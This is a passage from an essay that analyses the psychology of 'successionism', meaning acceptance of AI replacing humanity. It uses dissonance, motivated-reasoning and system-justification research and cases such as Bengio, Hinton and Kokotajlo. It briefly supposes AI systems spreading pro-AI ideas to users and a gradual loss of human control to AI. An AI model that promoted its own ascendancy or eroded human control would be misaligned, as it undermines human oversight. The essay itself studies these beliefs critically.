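4. People want to be on the winning side, so they feel pressure to embrace whatever seems inevitable.
5. Centuries of experience have taught people that technology makes life better, and this clashes with the arguments that AI is a threat.

He thinks that to relieve these tensions, people need a story that makes someone who works on AI a hero, puts her on the right side of history, and promises a good future. A builder who becomes a successionist can believe all three, even if she also believes that humanity will end.

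On this account, nobody has to invent successionism deliberately. People recombine existing ideas, and the combinations that relieve the most tension spread. Kulveit's examples of these ideas include contempt for humans as "dumb apes", the comparison of loyalty to humanity with racism, admiration for power, and the view that AIs are our children, which he illustrates with the roboticist Hans Moravec's phrase "mind children". He adds that AI systems may now spread milder versions, for example by talking to users about partnership and the moral status of AIs.

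He expects the pressure to be strongest when artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near, and among people socially close to those developing it. AGI means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. If he is right, successionism should become more common as AGI approaches, and researchers at leading laboratories should find it more tempting than people outside the field do.

Only some of the five tensions are dissonance in Festinger's sense. The builder's wish to be good conflicts with what she does, and faith in progress conflicts with the arguments about risk. Grief and dread are painful but involve no contradiction. A dentist who has never worked on AI can dread extinction, and accepting replacement might comfort him too, but he has no conduct to justify. Only the tension about wanting to be good is specific to builders.

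Kulveit quotes prominent people using these ideas, but the quotations don't show that the ideas spread because of dissonance. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when few people expected AGI soon, so at least one influential version of the idea appeared with little pressure from the prospect of imminent AGI. Kulveit could fairly answer that he is explaining why such ideas catch on, not why people first came up with them.

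The prediction about social closeness is hard to test. Jasmine Sun, who interviewed laboratory researchers, doesn't think successionism is common even among them, but this is weak evidence without a figure for people further away. Even if a survey found more successionists inside the laboratories than outside, dissonance wouldn't have to be the cause. People who like the idea of digital successors may be more likely to apply for the jobs, and laboratory staff also hear the arguments for it more often than outsiders do.

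### Yoshua Bengio looks away

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, has described this kind of pressure from his own experience. In 2023 he wrote about his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Around 2019 he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about losing control of AI. He understood the argument intellectually but hadn't digested what it meant for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

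He had reasons for feeling good about it that he says many AI researchers still found convincing in 2023. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and he expected society to enjoy large benefits long before anything dangerous arrived. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. Designing safety measures for future systems also seemed difficult at that point, since those systems would probably work quite differently.

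When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, he was too impressed by it to find those failures reassuring. He shortened his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed an open letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

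Bengio says it is painful to question the value of your work, because most people want to see themselves as good. He thinks human nature leads people to brush such thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. Kulveit makes much the same point about builders who want to be the heroes of their own stories.

But the comfort Bengio describes came from thinking the danger was remote. He never says he thought AI replacement would be good, or that he didn't mind it. He writes about how much he loves his young grandchild and how horrible it is even to think about catastrophe. His account is evidence that a builder can avoid thinking about a risk, but not that this avoidance turns into approval.

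His next steps fit Festinger's rule about resistance fairly well. He could easily keep a comfortable forecast while AI systems were poor, but ChatGPT made that much harder. He then changed his public position and planned to move his research towards safety, while keeping his values. Warning people about AI may also have let him keep his sense of having a good purpose, so a builder can feel like a hero without accepting successionism.

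Bengio is only one case, and a favourable one. According to TIME, he had never been tempted by industry salaries, so he could change course without giving up a company or a fortune. He is also describing his earlier thinking in hindsight. His view in 2019 that human-level AI was far off may have been an ordinary forecast that began to look like avoidance only after he came to think it was wrong.

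### The ways out

Builders have at least six ways to reduce the conflict, and approving of AI replacement is the strangest of them.

| What the builder does | What changes | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the job | Her conduct | She loses income, colleagues and part of her identity, and can't undo past work |
| Decides that the risk is low or distant | Her forecast | New AI systems and worried colleagues may contradict it |
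| Decides that someone else would do it anyway | Her sense of responsibility | It is less believable for a founder or leading scientist |
| Decides that it is better for her company to get there first | Her view of what the work achieves | Her company has to seem safer than its rivals |
| Stops thinking about it | Her attention | The news and her colleagues keep bringing it up |
| Approves of AI replacement | Her values | It clashes with love for particular people, and most people would find it appalling |

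When Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, he said he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't. He was talking about work he had already done, which quitting couldn't change. Resigning over the danger may even make past work harder to live with, because it means admitting that the danger is real.

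This answer seems to be common among builders. Many of Sun's interviewees gave it, though they more often pointed to the good that AI could do. Neither answer requires a builder to give up anything she values, so Festinger's rule would lead us to expect both.

Approving of AI replacement protects a builder from bad news better than these excuses do. If a new system is frighteningly capable, it is harder for her to believe the risk is low, and if her company cuts corners on safety, it is harder to believe it should win the race. But if she would welcome AI successors, she can raise her estimate of the risk as high as she likes without having to think her work is wrong. Approval also lets her think well of the fifteen years she has already spent working towards replacement.

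### One engineer's options

Suppose Ines puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10%, and this bothers her. The easiest response is to avoid the subject. That may be enough for months, until a colleague resigns over safety and everyone at lunch asks her what she thinks.

She could try to lower her 10% estimate. She has no proof of the figure, so she might talk herself down to 5%. But to reach a number that no longer worries her, such as one in a million, she would have to decide that many colleagues she respects are badly confused.

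Next she might reflect that her company would replace her within weeks, so her own contribution to the risk is minute. This is probably true and may well satisfy her, but it is less comforting if she does the sum. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of extinction by one in ten million means 800 deaths on average. She could add that her company is more careful than its competitors, in which case her work might save lives. For most people in her position, these two arguments together should be enough to relieve the dissonance.

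If these excuses work, she no longer feels much discomfort, and dissonance gives her no further reason to approve of AI replacement. People who claim that builders approve of it to feel better have to explain why the easier excuses weren't enough.

Suppose instead that her company has just released a system she considers reckless, she is too senior to believe that she doesn't matter, and she can't imagine doing anything else. She reads that digital minds could be happier and wiser than ours. Accepting this helps her only if the AIs that might replace us would be happier and wiser. If she thinks that four in five of the futures without humans contain only mindless machines, then 8 of the 10 percentage points she gives to those futures are as horrifying as before. She needs to believe that the AIs companies are likely to build would be worthy successors, which is the bold claim Kulveit complains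 about.

This belief may be easier to adopt than a low estimate of the risk, because nobody can yet test whether a future AI would be conscious or happy, so no new product will prove her wrong. Her attachment to other people is probably a much bigger obstacle. If she has a daughter, approving of AI replacement means being content with a future that her daughter may not live to see. She also has to hide the view from her family or put up with their reaction.

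### Which builders would approve

Dissonance theory therefore predicts that few builders will approve of AI replacement, and it gives some idea of who they would be. They would be too confident that replacement is coming to talk themselves out of it, and too important to the work to believe that someone else would do it without them. They would doubt that their own company was safer than the rest, but their work would be so central to their identity that they couldn't leave. Approval would also have to carry little social risk, either because they had few close ties to people who would be horrified or because their friends admired the view. This suggests a founder or senior scientist who socialises mostly with other AI people, rather than a junior engineer who can easily tell herself that she is replaceable.

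How much AI builders risk socially by approving of humanity's replacement depends heavily on the company they keep. At Daniel Faggella's Worthy Successor symposium, a builder would lose nothing by approving. The people Jaron Lanier described made approval easier still by treating parents' loyalty to humanity as a kind of infection. In groups like these, approval might even be the easiest excuse for building something one thinks is dangerous. But a wish to fit in could then explain the approval just as well as a guilty conscience could.

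The AI company researcher who told Sigal Samuel that he would be okay "on the cosmic level" if humans didn't survive may be the kind of builder dissonance theory predicts. But Samuel doesn't report how likely he thinks extinction is, how senior he is, or whether he justifies his job in other ways. Larry Page was certainly senior enough, but in Tegmark's account he was almost sure that digital life would turn out well, so he had no dread to relieve. A defender of the theory could reply that Page had relieved his dread by becoming optimistic. Checking that would require knowing what he expected from AI before he had so much at stake.

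## What money, status and advocacy do to the beliefs of builders

A builder's job can influence her beliefs without making her uncomfortable. Cognitive dissonance requires a conflict, such as doing work that you know may kill people. But if a stake in AI makes a builder read the arguments unfairly from the start, she may never form a belief that conflicts with her work. Researchers have studied this by giving people a stake in a question and seeing what they come to believe about it.

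### Learning which side you are on

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) based an experiment on a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. In each pair of participants, one bargained for the motorcyclist and the other for the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew they had the same information. Before bargaining, each said what settlement would be fair and guessed what the judge had awarded.

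People on opposite sides give very different answers to such questions. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) lists the results of several experiments of this kind. In one from 1993, with 160 participants, those on the injured person's side guessed an award from the judge that was $14,527 higher than their opponents' guess, and their figure for a fair settlement was $17,710 higher.

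The 1995 experiment varied when people learned their side. Some pairs knew before they read the testimony. Others found out only after answering both questions, so they had no side to favour when they answered. Pairs who already knew their sides disagreed more, by about one standard deviation on both questions, which is large for psychology. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found an effect about half as big.

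The participants had done nothing they needed to feel guilty about. They could also earn money by guessing the judge's award accurately, which gave them a reason to be impartial. Those who knew their side probably read the testimony as lawyers do, noticing what helped them, and then mistook the result for a fair view of the case. Ines may have read most of the arguments about AI risk in the same way, because she already had a career in AI when she came across them.

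Knowing a lot about AI may not protect a builder from motivated reasoning. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes staged negotiations in which failing to agree led to a strike that cost both parties money. Each party's idea of a fair outcome was biased in its own favour, and the larger these biases were, the longer the strikes lasted. Giving people more background information about the dispute made the biases worse, presumably because they had more material to choose from. The biases shrank after the parties bargained with each other.

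Money has a similar effect on advice. *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on which they chose. Advisers who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments gave more biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards. Gneezy and colleagues think the first group could deceive themselves about which investment was better, and so take the commission while still thinking of themselves as ethical. That is harder for advisers who have already judged one investment to be worse.

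Some advisers act on the biased view even when only their own money is at risk. In a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche, advisers who had earned a commission for recommending an asset were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it for themselves. An adviser who was only lying to clients would have had no reason to buy it.

These experiments show that a stake can influence moral judgements as well as forecasts, since whether a settlement is fair is a moral question. People can reasonably disagree about whether an injured motorcyclist deserves $30,000 or $45,000, but hardly anyone starts out unsure whether it would be bad for everyone they know to die. A stake probably has more influence on questions that already seem open, such as whether a digital mind could be as valuable as a human one.

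### Arguing for a living

Builders often earn money from AI and also have to argue for it. A founder has to persuade investors and recruits, and a company's policy staff have to persuade politicians. Schwardmann and colleagues tested how arguing affects belief by surveying 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the EU's freedom of movement. The debaters then had 15 minutes to prepare and could not research the topic.

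Just before the debate began, the researchers asked debaters how likely certain factual claims were to be true, and paid them for accuracy. Debaters thought claims that helped their own side were more likely to be true, and the two sides' estimates differed by about 7 percentage points. They also estimated how likely the side in favour of the motion was to win most of the other debates on it. Those estimates differed by about 6 points, although the debaters' own skill had no bearing on the answer.

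Hearing the other side for an hour didn't close these gaps. After the debate, the gap was about 5 points in factual beliefs and about 8 in confidence. At the two online competitions, the researchers repeated the factual questions on the second day and found that about 80% of the effect remained. They also offered some debaters there a €50 prize for accuracy instead of €5, which made no clear difference.

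The researchers attribute part of the effect to how the debaters prepared. The debaters spent most of their preparation time on arguments for their own side and failed to allow for this, so the arguments they had in mind seemed like a fair sample. Someone who writes speeches about the benefits of AI could make the same mistake without feeling torn about her work.

The result most relevant to AI replacement concerns debaters' values, which the researchers measured by letting them divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one that supported a side of the motion. Before the debate, the side a debater had to argue shifted her choice by only about a tenth of a step on a nine-step scale, which could easily have been chance. Her own politics shifted it by nearly four tenths of a step. The researchers suspect that debaters rushed this question at the online competitions. At the two held in person,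 the assigned side had a clearer effect, of nearly three tenths of a step. Even so, 15 minutes of advocacy changed debaters' factual beliefs more reliably than the causes they wanted to support.

The debate effects were also only about a fifth as large as the average effect in the laboratory studies on the list. The effects could be larger for builders, though, because a company's spokesperson argues for the same side for years, while debaters switch sides from round to round. More experienced debaters showed about half the usual bias in factual beliefs, and arguing both sides may have taught them to resist it.

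Believing your own case also has advantages. Debaters whose beliefs fit their assigned side got higher scores. Two of the same researchers describe an earlier experiment in *persuasion and self persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020). People became more confident that they had done well on an intelligence test when they learned they could make money by persuading others of it. They stayed more confident even when they had to bet on the result, and their confidence made them more persuasive. A founder who sincerely believes in her company should therefore find it easier to raise money than one who has to pretend.

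Few builders have to argue for AI replacement. Their audiences want to hear that AI will cure diseases, make money and remain under control, so advocacy should mostly lead builders to believe those things. Advocacy would strengthen belief in AI replacement only among people who argue for it, as Daniel Faggella does at his Worthy Successor events. Even Faggella chose his position, so he presumably found the idea attractive before he began promoting it.

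### A stake outside the laboratory

People may become builders because of what they already believe, so a survey comparing builders with everyone else wouldn't show that the job had changed their beliefs. In a better study, something close to chance would decide who gets a stake in AI.

A 2007 study by Di Tella and colleagues looked at squatters, some of whom had obtained property rights to their land in a way that was close to random. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, those who got the rights came to hold more pro-market beliefs. They hadn't done anything they needed to justify, and nobody had hired them to argue for markets.

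This is probably the closest thing to evidence that owning shares in an AI company could change someone's general outlook. But motivated reasoning may not be the cause. Owners might have learned from experience that property is useful, just as an engineer who works with AI every day may learn things about it that others don't know. The squatters also came to favour a system that was good for them, whereas an engineer who approves of human extinction favours something that would kill her.

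### Shares are worthless to the dead

Suppose Ines owns shares that will be worth $4 million if AI goes well and nothing if it kills everyone. At a 10% risk of extinction, her shares are worth $3.6 million on average. If she persuades herself that the risk is only 1%, they seem to be worth $3.96 million. Deciding that extinction would be fine doesn't make them seem more valuable. Her shares therefore give her a motive to believe that the risk is low and to hope that she is right.

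This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks money explains why builders accept AI replacement, but it is weaker for replacement without extinction. If AIs ran the world but still respected property, Ines could be enormously rich in a future she had no say in. Money could then make her keener on giving up control, though only if she expected the AIs to let her keep it. Critics of AI builders should therefore look for the influence of money much more among people who expect a comfortable retirement under AI rule than among people who say they don't mind dying.

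One reply is that Ines can benefit now from not minding extinction, even if she would gain nothing from extinction itself. If she earns $500,000 a year and expects the end in ten years, she can make $5 million before then, and accepting AI replacement removes a reason to give that up. Being wrong about it would also make very little difference to her personally, because if AI is going to kill everyone, having the correct opinion won't save her.

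This reply shows how money could favour acceptance. But if she believed the risk was low, she could keep the same salary and also look forward to spending the $4 million. That belief is much easier to state in public, too. Money therefore gives her a reason to accept extinction only if she can no longer believe it is unlikely.

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, Tristan Harris, who co-founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, cited Upton Sinclair's point that people won't question something if their salary depends on not seeing it (transcript by The Singju Post, 2026). He was explaining why people who sell optimism about AI don't talk about its risks. Their salaries give them a reason to deny the danger, but not to welcome it. He also thinks that some of them are lying and are building bunkers while promising abundance, which would mean they want to survive.

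Another reply is that accepting AI replacement helps builders oppose regulation. If digital successors would be better than us, a law that delays them does harm, however many human lives it protects. Larry Page seems to have reasoned a little like this, since Max Tegmark reports that Page worried paranoia would delay digital life. The argument might persuade colleagues who would otherwise support a slowdown. But it would backfire with the public, because voters would hear that a company opposes safety rules and doesn't mind if they die. In the interview, Tristan Harris mentions an NBC News poll in which 57% of Americans said AI's risks currently outweigh its benefits. A company would persuade these people far more easily by talking about cancer drugs or competition with China.

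### Fame after the end of the world

In the same interview, Harris (2026), *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, Tristan Harris explains why fame could matter to a builder even if money won't. He says that in nuclear war, each side knows the other doesn't want everyone to die, so each can trust the other a little. He thinks AI is different because the person who wins the race leaves something behind even if humanity dies. In his words, "The end of the world has your logo on it." The surviving AI might speak English instead of Chinese, or carry on one founder's vision instead of another's.

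He suspects that AI leaders have subconsciously accepted their own deaths and the end of the world, as long as they get to build the "digital god" that replaces us. He adds that they have an "ethical off-ramp" in the familiar excuse that somebody will build it anyway.

Suppose a founder rates a good human future at 100, extinction caused by a rival's AI at 0, and extinction caused by her own AI at 5, because it would carry her company's logo. If she is certain that AI will kill everyone, she should race, since 5 is better than 0. But if the risk of extinction is 12% if she races and 10% if she stays out, staying out has an expected value of 90 to her, while racing has at most 88.6, even assuming that her own AI would cause any extinction. She would have to rate extinction caused by her own AI above about 17 for racing to be the better choice.

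A modest wish for fame can drive someone to race if she is already convinced that extinction is coming, but otherwise it has little effect. Even the founder who races would stop every AI project in the world if she could, because she still thinks a human future is far better. She is resigned to AI replacement, and getting credit for building the AI is some consolation. To approve of replacement, she would have to value that credit above everything else she cares about.

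Fame also needs an audience, and Tristan Harris himself wonders who would be around to read the history book. The obvious answer is the AIs. A founder who hopes they will remember her has a motive to believe that they will have minds, and that their admiration will be worth something. Someone who believes this is close to thinking that AIs would be worthy successors, so the wish for fame could lead her to approve of AI replacing humanity. Many people care about what will outlive them, but an ordinary engineer can't expect an AI to remember her name, so this explanation fits founders and a few famous scientists.

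There is little evidence that any founder thinks this way. Tristan Harris's main example is Elon Musk, whom he recalls saying, "I decided I'd rather be around to see it than to not." Harris calls this a kind of surrender or death wish, and adds that Musk wants his own god to be the one that takes over. But Musk doesn't mention fame or building anything in that remark, and he may just have been curious. He also objected to AI replacement in an argument with Page. In another interview, transcribed by Cockatoo, Harris says that AI leaders feel they will die either way and would rather "light the fire and see what happens". This also sounds more like curiosity or recklessness than a wish to be remembered.

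Tristan Harris is an advocate too. He wants the public to be angry enough to demand limits on AI, and people will be angrier at a few builders racing to get the credit for an apocalypse than at a few who underestimate a risk. If 15 minutes of preparation can change a debater's beliefs, years of campaigning could have changed his. He may still be right about the builders' motives, but he is guessing, since he says those motives are subconscious.

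Builders can also enjoy status during their lifetimes, whether or not AI replaces humanity. An engineer who thinks she is helping to create the next stage of life has a grander job than one who thinks she is making office software. Status therefore gives her a reason to think that AI will be enormously important, while her shares give her a reason to think that it will be safe. But she needn't accept human replacement to gain that status, since curing every disease would be grand enough for most people and easier to explain to her family.

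### Builders who acted against their stake

Some builders have said or done things that their stake in AI gave them reason to avoid. According to Sam Harris, Geoffrey Hinton gave little credence to worries about controlling AI for years, then became about as worried as anyone. Harris finds this puzzling because Hinton hadn't really learned any new arguments. As Harris understands it, Hinton changed his mind when AI progressed much faster than people had expected. Hinton responded to the evidence even though his reputation rested on this technology. But he was 75 and already famous when he left Google, so he had less to lose than a researcher halfway through her career.

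When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later backed down and let former employees keep their equity, but he didn't know that it would, so his refusal is still good evidence that he meant what he said. His case shows that a large financial stake doesn't always silence people. It is weaker evidence of how such a stake affects someone who spends years making AI systems more powerful, because he worked on forecasting and governance and had worried about AI before he joined.

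Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he too seems to have given up money.

Like Musk, all three men show that a stake doesn't determine what a builder believes. But they consider AI replacement a catastrophe, so their cases can't show whether the people who accept it do so because of a stake. Nor can their cases show how often a stake changes someone's mind, because a person whose worries faded after she received her shares would have no reason to resign, and we would never hear about her. People who resign in protest can also gain status among those who share their fears, which offsets some of the loss of their equity.

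Resignations are rare, but many more builders have expressed concern while keeping their jobs. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, particularly when so many colleagues sign it too. And if all the companies slowed down together, the signatories' employers wouldn't fall behind. We can't calculate what percentage signed without knowing how many people had the chance to, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the letter.

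Tristan Harris says he has heard that about 20% of Anthropic's staff would want to pause right now if someone polled them, but he doesn't say where the number comes from. If it is even roughly right, many people there see a danger that, on Sinclair's view, their salaries should stop them from seeing. They still go to work, so the money may influence what they do about the danger more than whether they believe in it.

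## System justification and the belief that AI replacement is inevitable

System justification theory describes people who support arrangements that they didn't choose and that leave them worse off. It might explain why a nurse who has never worked on AI and owns no AI shares would say she doesn't mind AI taking over. Dissonance and a financial stake can't explain it, because she has no guilt about AI to relieve and no money to make from it.

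### Supporting what harms you

System justification theory comes from *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness* (Jost and Banaji, 1994). Psychologists had already suggested that people use stereotypes to defend themselves (ego-justification) or their group (group-justification). For example, a rich man who thinks poor people are lazy can feel that he deserves his money. But neither motive explains why a poor man would think the same, since the belief doesn't defend him or his group. Jost and Banaji also cite a study in which white, black and Hispanic people held much the same stereotypes of one another, despite large differences in status between the groups.

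Jost's *Précis for A Theory of System Justification* argues that people justify the social system even at the expense of their own interests and their group's. It describes this as "the tendency to justify what exists".

Ines could have all three motives. She might approve of AI replacement because it makes her own work look good, because it makes her colleagues look good, or because it seems to be the way the world is going. Only the last motive could influence the nurse.

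The theory doesn't obviously apply to AI replacement, though, because it hasn't happened. Humans are in charge now, so anyone who justifies what exists should want humans to stay in charge. The theory can explain acceptance only if people also justify arrangements they merely expect.

### The four conditions

*On Social Stability and Social Change* (Kay and Friesen, 2011) lists four conditions that make people more likely to justify a system: a threat to the system, dependence on it, inability to escape it, and little personal control. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*, Aaron Kay says that people in these conditions don't just put up with the system but "come to see it as what should be". If he is right, system justification theory predicts that people will approve of AI replacement rather than resign themselves to it.

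After the attacks of 11 September 2001, approval of President George W. Bush soared, as did support for Congress and the police. This suggests that people who see AI as a threat to human society would also rally round human institutions and oppose AI replacement. AI builders who see the threat as coming from a rival company or from China might instead rally round their own company. But that would make them want their company to win, which is different from wanting humans to lose control.

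In one experiment, students who felt dependent on their university defended a funding policy that came from it, but disapproved of the same policy when it came from the government. Students who felt dependent on the government did the opposite. AI builders depend on their employers for their income, so they probably give company policy the benefit of the doubt. Few outsiders depend on AI to that extent yet. If AI systems come to run hospitals and pay pensions, outsiders may start defending those systems for the same reason.

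In a study of inescapability, people read that men in their country earned 20% more than women. Those who felt they couldn't emigrate attributed the gap to innate differences between the sexes rather than to an unfair system. If an engineer and a nurse both think AI replacement is coming, they are equally unable to escape it. The engineer can leave her company, but neither of them can move somewhere that replacement wouldn't reach.

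Builders have much more personal control over AI development than outsiders do. A nurse has almost no say over what AI companies do, a junior engineer has a little, and a founder has a lot. System justification theory therefore predicts that approval of AI replacing humanity should be most common among outsiders and least common among founders. Dissonance theory predicts nearly the reverse, because founders find it hardest to think of themselves as replaceable.

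The people known to approve of AI replacement fit dissonance theory better when it comes to control. Larry Page, for example, had more control over AI than almost anyone. However, news outlets wouldn't report a nurse's approval, so the known cases are skewed towards powerful people. Some researchers at AI labs also seem to feel they have little control, since many told Jasmine Sun that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did.

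### Liking what seems likely

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) provides the main evidence that people justify what they expect. In the week before the American presidential election of November 2000, the researchers surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read a forecast, supposedly by experts with an excellent record. The forecasts ranged from a 51% to 43% win for Al Gore to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

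Republicans rated both Bush and Gore as more desirable when each seemed more likely to win. Democrats rated Gore as less desirable when his chances looked worse. They may also have rated Bush as more desirable when he looked likely to win, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party didn't change their ratings to match the forecast.

In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that their tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of changing over the next three years. Some read about an increase and others about a decrease, and the change was either very large or small. Students objected less to a very large increase when it was more likely, and were less keen on a very large decrease when it was less likely. The probability did not affect how they felt about small changes. Kay and colleagues concluded that people rationalize an expected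 outcome only if they care about it.

Experiments are needed because a survey can't show which belief came first. Kay and colleagues cite a study of 39 possible future events in which people's ratings of likelihood and desirability had an average correlation of 0.54. People may have come to see events as desirable because they expected them, or their wishes may have shaped their expectations. A survey that found more approval of AI replacement among people who expect it would have the same problem. Page, for instance, may have expected digital life to take over because the prospect appealed to him.

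Neither experiment led people to favor an outcome they had opposed. Republicans still rated Gore much lower than Democrats did, and students still preferred lower fees to higher ones. Similarly, someone horrified by AI replacement might become only slightly less horrified as it seemed more likely.

### Likely is not certain

Later experiments suggest that an engineer who thinks AI replacement is 80% likely might mind it more than one who thinks it is 20% likely. If people simply liked outcomes more as they became more likely, the first engineer would mind it less.

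In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons wanted to reconcile two bodies of research. One showed people rationalizing limits on their freedom, and the other showed people resenting those limits and wanting the forbidden thing more, which psychologists call reactance. Laurin and her colleagues suspected that people's reaction depends on whether the limit is certain.

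In one experiment, 76 students were first told that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some also read that the government had decided to reduce the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. Others read that it would come into effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing about a law, those who thought it was certain were more favourable to lower limits, while those who thought it was only likely were less favourable. Both effects came from students who drove often.

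In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Some read that the ban was certain, some that there was only a small chance of officials voting against it, and some that there was a reasonable chance. When the ban was certain and would apply to them, people said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. When it was uncertain, they said it mattered more, and the size of the chance made no difference. People who read about India showed neither reaction, which suggests that the others weren't simply inferring from the government's plan that the ban was a good idea.

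Kristin Laurin explained the result to the Association for Psychological Science in *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*. If she can't do anything about a restriction, she said, "I'm better off if I just give up," but if she has a chance of beating it, wanting the restricted thing more will motivate her to fight.

These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, in which people became steadily more favourable to an outcome as its probability rose, even though it was never certain. This may be because a ban takes away something people are used to doing, whereas higher fees or an unwanted president don't forbid anything. AI replacement would take away people's ability to set and achieve goals, so in this respect it is more like a ban.

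On this account, only a person who feels sure that nothing can stop AI replacement has a motive to make peace with it. This fits Joe, who stopped minding once he had lost hope. But almost nobody has grounds to be certain of AI replacement, so a builder who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10%, or even 90%, should become more attached to humanity's future.

Many people building AI do feel certain that somebody will build superintelligence. By the same logic, they would come to like the idea of it being built, but not the idea of a disaster they still consider avoidable.

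Laurin and colleagues also point out that how certain people feel may matter more than the facts. Anyone who persuades the public that AI replacement is inevitable could therefore weaken resistance to it, even if the claim is false. Saying that it is very likely but avoidable should strengthen resistance. If so, people who warn about AI should avoid making the outcome sound settled.

The tuition experiment had about 17 students for each version of the question, the speed limit experiment had about 25 people in each group, and the phone experiment had about 32. These groups are too small, like those in the older dissonance experiments, so the exact point at which resistance turns into acceptance is very uncertain.

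Researchers could test whether the idea applies to AI replacement by randomly assigning people to be told that it is certain, very likely or avoidable, and then asking them how bad replacement would be. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment of this kind.

### The day after

Rationalization seems to strengthen once an expected change has happened. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, on a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. In each case, people rationalized the change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before.

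Before-and-after comparisons have a weakness that Kay and colleagues had pointed out in older research on elections: news coverage and the winner's behaviour change too. Laurin studied three very different events, so something like an inauguration speech is less likely to explain the whole pattern. The size of the effect also varies. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, but the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage produced a smaller shift.

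If humans lost control to AI gradually, they could rationalize each step after it happened, which they couldn't do if AI killed everyone at once. An AI might first set a company's budget, then decide who gets a hospital bed, then draft the laws. Someone who objected to each step beforehand might mind it less a week after it happened, and could end up content with a world run by AIs without ever hearing an argument for AI replacement.

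People might object less to AI replacing humans if each step looked like a convenience. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay et al., 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they noticed it but had little mental capacity to spare. For example, a hospital that advertises shorter waiting times from AI is unlikely to mention that doctors can no longer overrule the software.

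This seems to be the most plausible way system justification could lead people to accept AI replacement, but it can't explain the people who already accept it, because the replacement hasn't happened.

### Criticisms of the theory

The most disputed part of system justification theory is the claim that people support a system against their own interests. Supporters have claimed that people whom the system disadvantages can be more motivated to justify it than people who benefit from it, especially when personal and group interests are weak. Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears (2016) report that evidence against the theory has accumulated from large studies across many countries and from experiments. Researchers who study social identity have also opposed the theory, putting more weight on what people stand to gain through their groups.

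One reply is Kay and Friesen's view that the motive to justify the system depends on circumstances. If people do so only when the system is threatened, or when they depend on it, cannot escape it or feel little personal control, a survey that ignores these conditions could easily miss the motive. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory almost as hard to refute as dissonance theory.

Supporters of system justification theory could also give up the claim that disadvantaged people support the system more than advantaged people do, without losing much that matters here. The experiments on elections, fees and speed limits compare people who expect an outcome with people who think it less likely or haven't heard about it, so their results could hold even if that claim is false.

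If the critics are right, though, the theory is less useful for explaining why the nurse puts up with AI. She may do so because she expects it to cure diseases, or because she has never thought about it, and in neither case would she be defending a system against her own interests.

### From speed limits to extinction

A driver who faces a lower speed limit loses a few minutes a day, which is a far smaller loss than the death of everyone she knows. The experiments give conflicting hints about how people would respond to losses between these two extremes.

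In these studies, people rationalized outcomes only when they cared about them. They rationalized large fee changes but not small ones, and only frequent drivers rationalized the speed limit. People care more about survival than about fees or speed limits, so they might rationalize extinction even more.

But Laurin and colleagues suggest that some restrictions are too sudden or abhorrent to rationalize even when they are certain. Their hypothetical example is the American government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on. Most people would surely put extinction in the same category. Kay and colleagues also note that people sometimes rebel, and say that more research is needed to find the limits of rationalization.

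Everybody expects one terrible outcome, their own death. Many people say death is natural or gives life meaning, but they might well think differently if they could choose to live for a thousand years in good health. This suggests that certainty can soften people's view of something very bad. But people who accept their own deaths often take comfort in what will outlive them, such as their children and their country. Extinction would take that comfort away, so being at peace with dying is weak evidence that a person could come to approve of humanity dying out.

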